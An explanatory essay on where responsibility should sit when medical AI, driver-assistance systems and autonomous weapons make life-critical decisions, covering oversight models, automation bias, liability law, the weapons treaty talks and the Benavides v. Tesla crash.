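# Human Oversight of Medical AI, Automated Vehicles and Industrial Safety Systems: Where Final Responsibility for Life-Critical Decisions Should Sit

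## What final responsibility for a machine's decision means

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person monitors the system and can step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, car makers, chemical plants and armed forces rely on it because their machines now make, or nearly make, decisions that can kill. Software reads scans and recommends drug doses, cars steer and brake for their drivers, and control systems shut down a plant faster than an operator could read the gauges. People often demand that a human keep final responsibility for such decisions, but "final responsibility" can mean at least three things, so two people who both accept the demand may want quite different arrangements.

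### Authority, answerability and liability

Decision authority is the power to make, stop or reverse a decision in time to affect the outcome. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision afterwards and to accept blame or professional sanction for it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or, in criminal law, to face punishment for it.

In a hypothetical hospital ward at night, bedside monitors feed a program that sorts real emergencies from false alarms. A patient's blood oxygen drops, the program attributes the drop to a slipped sensor, no alarm sounds, and the patient dies. The nurse had decision authority because she could have walked to the bed, checked the patient and called a doctor. The hospital's medical director, who approved the program and its settings, has to explain to the family and the regulator why the ward depended on it. The manufacturer may have to pay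 compensation if a court finds the program defective. Different facts would divide responsibility differently. If the nurse had switched the alarm off because it annoyed her, she would have to answer for the death herself, and her employer would probably pay the compensation.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), uses the example of a damaged car to separate answerability from liability. Someone who drives into a neighbour's parked car owes the neighbour an explanation straight away. The explanation may clear the driver if a child ran into the road or the steering failed despite regular servicing. A driver who skipped the servicing can explain the crash just as fully but still deserves blame. Duff counts blame as a kind of liability. For decisions made by machines, it is more useful to group blame with answerability, because inquiries and professional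 bodies can blame and discipline people without awarding damages.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats causing a harm as only one element of liability and blame, alongside the duties that come with a person's role. The program on the ward was a cause of the death, but no legal system treats software as a person, and on the paper's account it cannot be morally responsible either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The inquiry therefore has to turn to people and institutions. The paper also considers whether anybody could perform a given role. A driver cannot fulfil a duty to take over a self-driving car instantly, even after agreeing to it.

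### In, on and out of the loop

A person's actual authority over a machine's action depends on whether and when they can intervene. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. For example, an infusion pump proposes a dose and a nurse confirms it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as a driver does in a car that steers itself along a motorway. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without anyone intervening, as an airbag does.

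*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply corrections that improve the model. A supplier who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles.

A good way to tell whether a person is in the loop or on the loop is to ask what happens if they do nothing. In the loop, no decision follows. On the loop, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines it, the machine produces its decision by default and the human can only prevent, modify or override it. An inattentive supervisor therefore lets every decision through, but looks the same from the outside as one who studied the decision and agreed with it. The definition deliberately leaves open how to judge a supervisor who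 watches closely and chooses not to intervene. The difference between these two supervisors matters a great deal for answerability, because only the attentive one made a judgement.

Being asked to approve a machine's decision may also give a person less control than it seems to. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, model the human as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a machine can consult while it works. They count a question to the human as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and they do not count stopping the machine as an output. If a driver can only take or ignore the single route on the screen, the driver is asked no real question, and they call this trivial monitoring. A driver who picks one of several routes completes the calculation, and one who exchanges questions and answers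 with the route planner shapes it throughout.

By this measure, many people who approve machine decisions are trivial monitors. The term understates the value of being able to stop the machine, which is often the one action that saves a life. Closer human involvement makes the combined system's behaviour harder to predict and explain, because each real choice given to the person adds to the number of things the system might do. Chiodo and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between explaining such a system technically and attributing legal responsibility for it.

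Human oversight has to suit the time available as well as the danger. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) assigns active human involvement to medium and high risks and supervision to low ones. That suits its clinical-trial examples, such as screening participants, where a researcher has time to look. It doesn't work when a dangerous situation requires a fast response, because an emergency brake that waited for approval would be useless. In such cases a person has to make the decision earlier, when choosing whether to install the brake and how to set it. Some writers call the person with that power the human in command.

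### What an overseer needs

Someone can hold any of these positions and still be unable to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for oversight that reduces risk:

- *Causal power.* The overseer can do something that changes the outcome. A broken stop button gives no such power, and neither does an override that is available for a split second.
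- *Epistemic access.* The overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what danger is coming and which action would avert it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control.* The overseer can choose that action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to reduce the risk, and no rival aim, such as a productivity target, crowds that out.

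On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also exactly the conditions that make a person morally responsible. If that is right, an employer who takes away an overseer's information or time also takes away the grounds for blaming the overseer. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying their account directly to the law, which has its own definitions that vary.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, builds on the same conditions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) puts much of the responsibility for meeting them on the organisations that build and use the systems. They must give reviewers enough time for the judgement in question, train them on examples of the system's failures, and make sure that nobody suffers for overriding it. This protection matters because an operator who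 wrongly overrides the machine can be blamed in a way that one who went along with it cannot. Sterz and colleagues add that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. The EDPS also rejects the idea that a reviewer can make up for a poor system, since subtle errors get past even trained people.

These conditions failed in the case of the silent alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's knowledge into whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. The night nurse did not have the information, because the program had suppressed the signal she relied on, so better training in reading alarms would not have helped. The paper also describes oversight away from the bedside, by engineers and safety officers who study a system's behaviour over days or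 weeks and can redesign it, and by compliance staff who enforce the rules. An engineer who compared the suppressed alarms with patients' records might have found the fault months earlier, but a review begun that night would have been too slow to rescue a patient.

European Union law partly reflects this thinking. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets this as requiring a human who can override the system, not one who is merely present. An amending law has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the Act's main list of high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The paper argues that until late 2027 contracts, if anything,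 will determine whether the human fallback is real.

### Why capable people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should have raised doubt. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely with systems that work well, because it is rational for a busy person to attend to other things while a reliable machine runs. If nothing bad happens for long enough, this habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

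Seeing the machine's answer first also draws reviewers' attention to the evidence that fits it. Reviewers can guard against this by forming their own view before they see the machine's, but people like the system less when they have to work that way, and in an emergency there may be no time. More suspicion does not always help either, because people sometimes override a machine that was right. The EDPS concludes that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were acting on its own.

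The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial process control. Designers automate what they can, often because they regard the operator as unreliable, and leave the operator the rest. This is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. A takeover comes when something unusual is already wrong, so it requires more skill than routine running did, but the operator has stopped practising. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, which people build up only by controlling the process and seeing the results.

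Operators also need to understand the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to do this, whereas someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. She also argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody, such as a nurse on a night shift, has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Bainbridge's deepest objection concerns machines installed because they decide better than people. If human judgement was inadequate for the decision, it is hard to see how a human could check the machine's, and she called such checking "an impossible task".

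She wanted shutdown to be automatic where it is simple and cheap. She held that failures that unfold within seconds need an automatic response, and that if nobody can make one reliable enough, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She did not conclude that people should leave the control room, but where they must still take over, they need regular hands-on control or practice on a simulator. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies. It applies most strongly to a supervisor who waits for a rare event, and it is less clear how far it applies to a doctor who reads scans all day and so keeps practising.

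### Who takes the blame

An overseer in this position is still the most visible person when something goes wrong. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when a system he or she barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish developed the idea from a nuclear accident and an airliner crash, and acknowledged that this can happen without anyone intending it. Porter and colleagues describe a legal counterpart, the "liability sink", in which the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, while those who designed, bought or understaffed the system escape attention.

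Operators can still be at fault. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at the nuclear plant made the accident worse, and Porter and colleagues treat an operator's share of fault as a matter of degree. The opposite worry is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias raised this worry in 2004 about learning machines in general, and participants in the later debate over autonomous weapons proposed meaningful human control as an answer. An organisation that uses an overloaded reviewer to fill the gap gains someone to blame but no control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who approves three hundred proposals a day from an AI system that can freeze borrowers' accounts. It argues that, under data protection law, the reviewer's approval transfers no responsibility, and the company that runs the system still answers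 for the frozen accounts. The book offers this as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between such a company and its reviewer.

### How the law decides who pays

Courts mostly apply rules that are older than these machines. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the usual claim is negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person in that role would take. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. On the ward, the nurse may have skipped a round that a careful nurse would have made, the hospital may have cut night staff because it trusted the program, and the manufacturer may have tested the program badly. A court could find any or all of them negligent.

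Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. The defect may lie in the design, in the manufacture of a particular unit or in missing warnings. The claimant still has to prove the defect and its link to the harm, which is hard when software is known to err sometimes. If a program wrongly dismisses one real emergency in a thousand, lawyers will argue over whether that miss was a defect or the ordinary performance of a useful product. American courts often settle design disputes by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took enough care. The European Commission proposed a directive to ease the problems of evidence in AI cases, but withdrew it in February 2025.

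Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage, so several can be liable even where only one person could have acted in time. Suppose a court values the loss at $1 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the manufacturer, 30 percent to the hospital and 10 percent to the patient, who had pulled the sensor loose. The patient's family then recovers $900,000. In many American states, the family would recover nothing if the patient's side bore more than half the fault. Jurisdictions also differ on whether one defendant may have to pay another's unpaid share.

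An employer is usually liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If a nurse is negligent, the hospital pays, though the nurse may still have to answer to a professional board. The rule generally does not cover independent contractors, so a hospital may not have to pay for the negligence of a doctor who has permission to practise there but is not an employee.

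Criminal liability leads to punishment, and it normally requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind, meaning that the person intended the harm, knew of it or recklessly ran the risk. Ordinary negligence is often not enough, although many legal systems punish gross negligence that kills. Companies can be prosecuted too, but an employer cannot serve an employee's prison sentence. Some offences require no guilty mind, though Duff thinks it unjust to convict people because of facts they could not be blamed for not knowing. British food law takes a middle course, under which a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food commits an offence unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Under a similar rule for dangerous machines, once the prosecution had proved the harm, the company running the machine would have to prove that it had taken such precautions, even if nobody had yet shown who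 was careless.

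## Autonomous weapons and the argument for human control

The demand for human control over lethal machines took its present form in the debate over autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has switched it on. Its sensors detect heat, shape or movement, and it fires when the readings match a stored target profile. This definition includes landmines, as a crude example, and ships' guns that fire by themselves at incoming missiles, but excludes programs that only recommend targets to an officer.

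The case for keeping autonomous weapons under human control rests on concerns about blame, dignity, the laws of war and predictability. People often treat these as a single concern, but a weapon could raise some of them without raising the others.

### The case against letting a weapon choose

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make it hard to assign blame. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person knew roughly what it would do and could control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias thought it would then be unjust to hold either of them responsible, so society had to give up such machines or accept that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm they caused. His examples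 were civilian, and included a lift that adapts to its traffic and a program for diagnosing cancer.

Robert Sparrow applied the worry about responsibility to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have already surrendered, which would be a war crime if a pilot did it. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could choose wrongly, and its choices are less attributable to them the more independently it acts. The commander ordered the mission but did not pick that target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

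This argument is weakest when applied to the commander. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that she cannot predict its targets has chosen to take that risk, and a court martial could reasonably blame her for it. The remaining gap in responsibility is narrower. It covers cases where a weapon passed sound tests and an officer used it within its limits, but it still killed the wrong people. Armies already face similar cases, such as when a guided bomb's fin jams, and they usually treat them as accidents.

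The claim about dignity would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes, so testing weapons cannot settle the disagreement over it. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objects that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a human being should have to deliberate before taking a life and bear the weight of having done so. Critics reply that an artillery shell doesn't deliberate either, although the gunner does at least decide where and when to fire it. They add that a dead soldier gains little from someone having deliberated first.

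The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. In its position paper, the ICRC says people must make these judgements in context and remain accountable for them. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when, so she has to judge in advance whether each strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. This is feasible for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. It is much harder for a weapon that targets vehicles in a town, where a bus used by troops in the morning may be full of schoolchildren by noon. It is harder still for a weapon that targets people, because they can surrender or be wounded in the seconds before it fires.

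The argument for human control mainly supports narrow limits on where, when and against what an autonomous weapon may operate. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Armed forces already largely work this way. The ICRC reports that they mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

If a weapon's software learns after activation, or works in a way nobody can explain, the weapon is unpredictable and its user cannot limit its effects. The ICRC considers that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature. Much of the rest of the case for human control also depends on unpredictability. Matthias's responsibility gap arises because nobody could foresee the machine's behaviour, and a commander can't judge strikes in advance if she can't foresee them. A thoroughly predictable weapon would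 remove most of these worries, but not the objection from dignity. That may be why the ICRC asks for two separate bans, one on unpredictable weapons and one on those that target people. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for other autonomous weapons to be restricted but not banned.

### What governments have agreed

The United States has a looser requirement. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer can exercise this judgement well before a strike, for instance when deciding whether to send the weapon into an area. In 2018 the US government told the UN talks on these weapons that human judgement did not require manual control. The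 department also requires weapons to perform reliably under realistic conditions and their users to follow the law of war. However, the directive bans no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and it does not apply to mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision left old ambiguities in place.

The ICRC demands "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Besides the two bans, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation, and it wants supervisors who can step in and switch the weapon off in time. An officer's careful decision to deploy could satisfy the American wording, but the ICRC would also require a weapon whose effects she can foresee.

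States tried to settle the matter in November 2026 in Geneva, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. An expert group had prepared a draft that required human judgement and control, realistic testing and adequate predictability. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the draft but objected that it lacked a ban on weapons that target people and that the group had dropped a rule confining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. The group had adopted a weaker report in September.

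Around 100 countries wanted binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, any state can block a decision. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold favours a treaty, but the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, also confirmed the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

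The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. States put off deciding whether it will be legally binding and have not agreed which weapons it would forbid. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. No treaty therefore defines "meaningful human control", and people who apply the phrase to hospitals or roads are not using a settled legal standard.

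### How philosophers made the idea general

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a definition that fits any automated system in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons.
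- *Tracing.* At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person also recognises that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

Suppose a car steers itself down its lane towards a stationary lorry. The driver has good reason to want it to stop, but the car doesn't respond to that reason, so it fails the tracking condition even if the driver's hands are on the wheel. The tracing condition depends on who understood the danger. If the driver believed that the car would brake for lorries and the engineers knew that it often would not, the behaviour traces to the engineers.

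Drivers, passengers and pedestrians want different things, so a designer has to decide whose reasons the car should track. In *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons by how closely they connect to the vehicle's movements. An intention to overtake is close, a plan to get home safely is further away, and society's interest in safe roads is further still. A car that refuses to overtake on a blind bend goes against its driver's immediate intention but serves the more distant reasons. On this view, it may be under more meaningful control than a car that overtakes whenever the driver wants it to.

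*Autonomy in Surgical Robots and Its Meaningful Human Control* (2019), by Fanny Ficuciello, Guglielmo Tamburrini and colleagues, argues that the form of control should vary with the robot's level of autonomy and with the part of the body, distinguishing rigid anatomy from soft. Bone stays where the scan showed it, so a surgeon can sensibly approve a whole cutting plan beforehand. Bowel shifts and stretches as the robot works, so a surgeon who approved a line of stitches a minute ago may now have good reason to stop it. A robot that tracks her reasons has to detect the movement and pause, or let her stop the stitching.

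The definition usefully covers machines that act too fast for anyone to supervise. An airbag can satisfy both conditions if its engineers understood it and set it to fire only in serious crashes. But this stretches the ordinary meaning of "control", since nobody can stop the airbag once the crash begins. The people who designed and approved it now hold authority over the decision. Anyone who uses the phrase should specify whether they want this kind of control or a person who can intervene while the machine is operating.

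In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also divided Matthias's gap into four. The hospital ward from the previous section, where a program silenced an alarm and a patient died, could contain all of them:

- *Culpability gap.* Nobody deserves blame, because nobody could have foreseen that the program would dismiss this particular signal.
- *Moral accountability gap.* The nurse cannot explain to the family why the alarm stayed silent, because she doesn't understand the program.
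- *Public accountability gap.* The hospital cannot explain it to an official inquiry, perhaps because the manufacturer keeps the program's workings secret.
- *Active responsibility gap.* The engineers never thought of preventing such deaths as their job, so they did not look for the fault in advance.

These gaps need different remedies. Clearer software might let the nurse explain the silence, but it would do little about engineers who don't see patients' safety as their concern. Paying the family would not close any of the gaps by itself.

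### Measuring the person's share

A person can have the final say over a machine and still have almost no influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure that influence. They use entropy, which in information theory measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has none. If Y is the machine's output and Z is the action finally taken, the human's causal share is:

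Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the machine's output, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the model, only the machine and the human affect the action, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the human. The share is 0 if the machine's output fully determines the action and 1 if it has no effect on it. In the full version, Y covers everything the machine sensed, inferred and selected.

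For example, suppose a machine examines 200 objects and labels 100 of them targets. An operator who can always overrule it follows the label in 90 cases out of every 100, whichever label it gives. She fires at 90 objects labelled as targets and at 10 of the others, which makes 100 out of 200, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the label is known, she has a 90 percent chance of following it, and the remaining uncertainty is:

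H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is therefore about 47 percent. If she follows the machine 99 times in 100, her share drops to 8 percent. If she always follows it, her share is zero, even though she makes the final decision every time.

Douer and Meyer then modelled an operator and a machine that have different evidence about the same object, and assumed that the operator combines both sets of evidence perfectly. When the machine could tell targets from other objects more than twice as well as the operator, her share of responsibility fell below 20 percent, and at more than three times it was close to zero. Her share was 40 to 60 percent when both were equally good, and 60 to 80 percent when both were equally poor. Her share also rose, even with a far better machine, if she and the designers weighed the possible mistakes very differently, because the machine's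 advice then suited her aims less well.

These figures come from a theoretical model, not from observing operators. The model leaves out time, so a human in the loop and a human on the loop get the same score, although in practice a person on the loop may have only a second to react. A high score doesn't prove good oversight, since an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 percent. An operator who carefully checked an excellent machine and found nothing to correct would score zero. The measure also averages over many decisions, so it can't show who was responsible for a particular death.

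Douer and Meyer offer a useful warning to people who write rules. They call simple demands for a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile", since the human may take the blame for outcomes he or she hardly affected. As machines improve, Douer and Meyer see a choice between letting the machines act alone and limiting their use. They fear that the compromise of putting a person beside an ever better machine will keep people there only to satisfy regulators.

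### The premises outside war

Pope Leo XIV has extended the principle of human control beyond weapons. Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* that on 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His position groups these decisions by what is at stake. The military argument depends on more than the stakes, and its premises change when the machine is a car or a hospital program.

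Matthias worried about both liability and moral responsibility. Liability is much less of a worry in civilian life than in war. An injured pedestrian can claim against a driver's insurer and a patient can sue a hospital, but the family of a civilian killed in a lawful attack generally has no right to compensation under international law. Compensation still leaves a culpability gap. A driverless car might kill a child although everyone who built and ran it took proper care, and the parents would then have compensation but nobody to blame. That is hard for them, but courts and families have long had to deal with blameless accidents, such as when a sound tyre bursts. The gap is more troubling in war because somebody sent the machine out to kill.

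The objection from dignity applies more strongly to autonomous weapons than to most cars and medical systems, because a weapon kills the person it selects on purpose. Someone who dies because a car braked late was not selected, and the car's designers were trying to keep everyone alive. Patients who know the risks can also consent to a machine's involvement, which nobody under attack can do, although an unconscious patient can't consent and a pedestrian never agreed to share the road with driverless cars. In civilian use, the objection is strongest where a program chooses between people, for example by ranking patients for the last intensive-care bed. A patient who loses the bed has good reason to want a human being to hear her case, even if the ranking is accurate.

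Civilian law seldom requires anyone to form a judgement at the moment of harm. It requires people to take reasonable care and products to be safe enough, and a company can often meet both standards without anyone watching the machine. The ICRC's method applies to civilian machines better than its rules do. Someone has to work out in advance what situations the machine may meet and confine it to those it can handle, as a company does when it restricts driverless taxis to mapped streets. Whoever sets those limits then makes the most important decisions.

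The argument for human control of autonomous weapons rests partly on their unpredictability. Doctors can't predict which patient will react badly to a drug, but they prescribe it on the basis of trials that show how often this happens. Testing can likewise show how often a civilian machine fails, even if no one can predict a particular failure. Weapons are harder to test this way because the enemy tries to fool them and the next war may differ greatly from the test conditions. Conditions on roads and in hospitals change more slowly, though a software update can alter every car in a fleet overnight, and a program tested in one hospital may fail on another's patients. In civilian life, unpredictability is mostly a reason for testing and continued monitoring, and requiring a human veto over each decision needs a further argument.

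Such a veto can also do harm. With an attack weapon, the safe choice when in doubt is usually to hold fire. Missile defence is an exception, because an incoming missile may sink the ship if the crew holds fire. Civilian machines often have no equivalent safe choice, since braking hard on a motorway or stopping a drug infusion can be as deadly as continuing.

Suppose a program makes 100,000 treatment decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A doctor with a veto catches half of those errors but also overrules one in every hundred correct decisions, or 999. Patients now get 1,049 wrong decisions instead of 100. To break even, the doctor could wrongly overrule only about one correct decision in 2,000. This assumes every wrong decision does equal harm. If a mistaken veto only delayed treatment by an hour while the program's errors were fatal, the veto might well be worth keeping. The calculation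 matters more as machines improve, and driverless cars and diagnostic programs have already outperformed people in some comparisons.

### Objections to relying on human control

Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that they mostly rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they cannot do, such as telling a good recommendation from a bad one. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by letting agencies defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would also have a chance to review the plan before adoption.

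A defender of human control can reply that many reviewers fail because they have too little time or information, and that an employer can supply both. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency that has fixed those problems should be able to produce the evidence it requires. The policies he studied concerned officials deciding matters such as criminal sentences and public benefits, so his findings may apply less well to a surgeon who can see a robot's mistake directly. But they still undermine any rule that requires a human reviewer without checking what the reviewer achieves.

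Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reached a related conclusion in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They warn that combining a human and a machine may produce the weaknesses of both, rather than the strengths of both as lawmakers often assume, along with new weaknesses that arise when the machine hands over to the human. A human can also have several purposes in such a system, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected and taking responsibility, and can serve one well while failing at another. For example, a doctor who explains a program's diagnosis kindly may protect the patient's dignity while catching none of the program's mistakes. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state what the human is for and then regulate the whole system so that the person can do it.

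Some critics doubt that human control is necessary, because the law can hold someone liable without it. Employers pay for their employees' negligence, and under international nuclear conventions the operator of a power plant pays for damage from an accident even if it was not at fault. A legislature could likewise make manufacturers liable for accidents caused by their driverless cars, and nobody would need to supervise a car just so that someone could be held liable.

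This objection succeeds on compensation, but compensation comes after the death. Liability prevents further deaths only if the party that pays can change the machine, which is a reason to place liability on whoever controls the design and the conditions of use. A manufacturer can also settle a claim without explaining what went wrong, so the family may be paid and still not know why the car failed to stop. Punishment is even harder to separate from control, because a car owner can insure against having to pay for a crash she could not have prevented, but not against going to prison for it.

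## Tesla's Autopilot and the driver who must supervise

Driver assistance steers and brakes a car while a person remains legally the driver. That person is "on the loop", meaning they must watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. Two deaths show how differently American law can treat the people and companies involved. After a test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the driver supervising it was convicted of a crime, and prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had built the system. After a Tesla killed a woman in Florida in 2019, a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, even though the driver admitted he had been reaching for his phone.

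### How driver assistance works

Tesla's Autopilot has two main parts. Cruise control keeps to a set speed and slows for a car ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The car also has a forward collision warning and an automatic emergency brake, which act in the last moments before a crash.

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, grades driving automation from 0 to 5:

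| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or acts for a moment, as an emergency brake does | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road constantly and step in without a prompt |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions and can reach a safe stop alone | Nothing, within those conditions |
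| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The levels describe what the driver and the car are each supposed to do, not how safe the car is. An unfinished prototype of a Level 4 car needs a supervisor just as much as a Level 2 car does. Autopilot is a Level 2 system. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) see a paradox in Level 2, because drivers have much less to do but must stay constantly attentive. From Level 3 upwards, the car itself has to detect when it needs help, and some laws for such cars free the occupant from liability.

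Manufacturers know that drivers' attention drifts, so the car monitors it. The older method uses a sensor that detects the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If it detects no hand for a while, the car shows a message, then chimes, and finally switches Autosteer off for the rest of the drive, which an expert in the Florida case called a "strikeout". This sensor can't distinguish a driver watching the road from one reading a text message with a hand on the wheel. The newer method uses a camera that follows the driver's eyes and head.

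### The crash in Key Largo

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts of *Benavides v. Tesla*, most of which the two sides agreed on before the trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph because it was not on a highway. He then pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Autosteer kept working, but about a minute before the crash a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

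McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which would have given him about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert. At 62 mph the car covers about 150 feet in that time, so the alert would have been little use even to a driver looking at the screen. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brake.

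McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that he had known it was his job to drive safely and that the car would not stop at signs, but that he had expected it to stop for a parked car. A driver can know that he is responsible and still think that a few seconds of inattention will do no harm.

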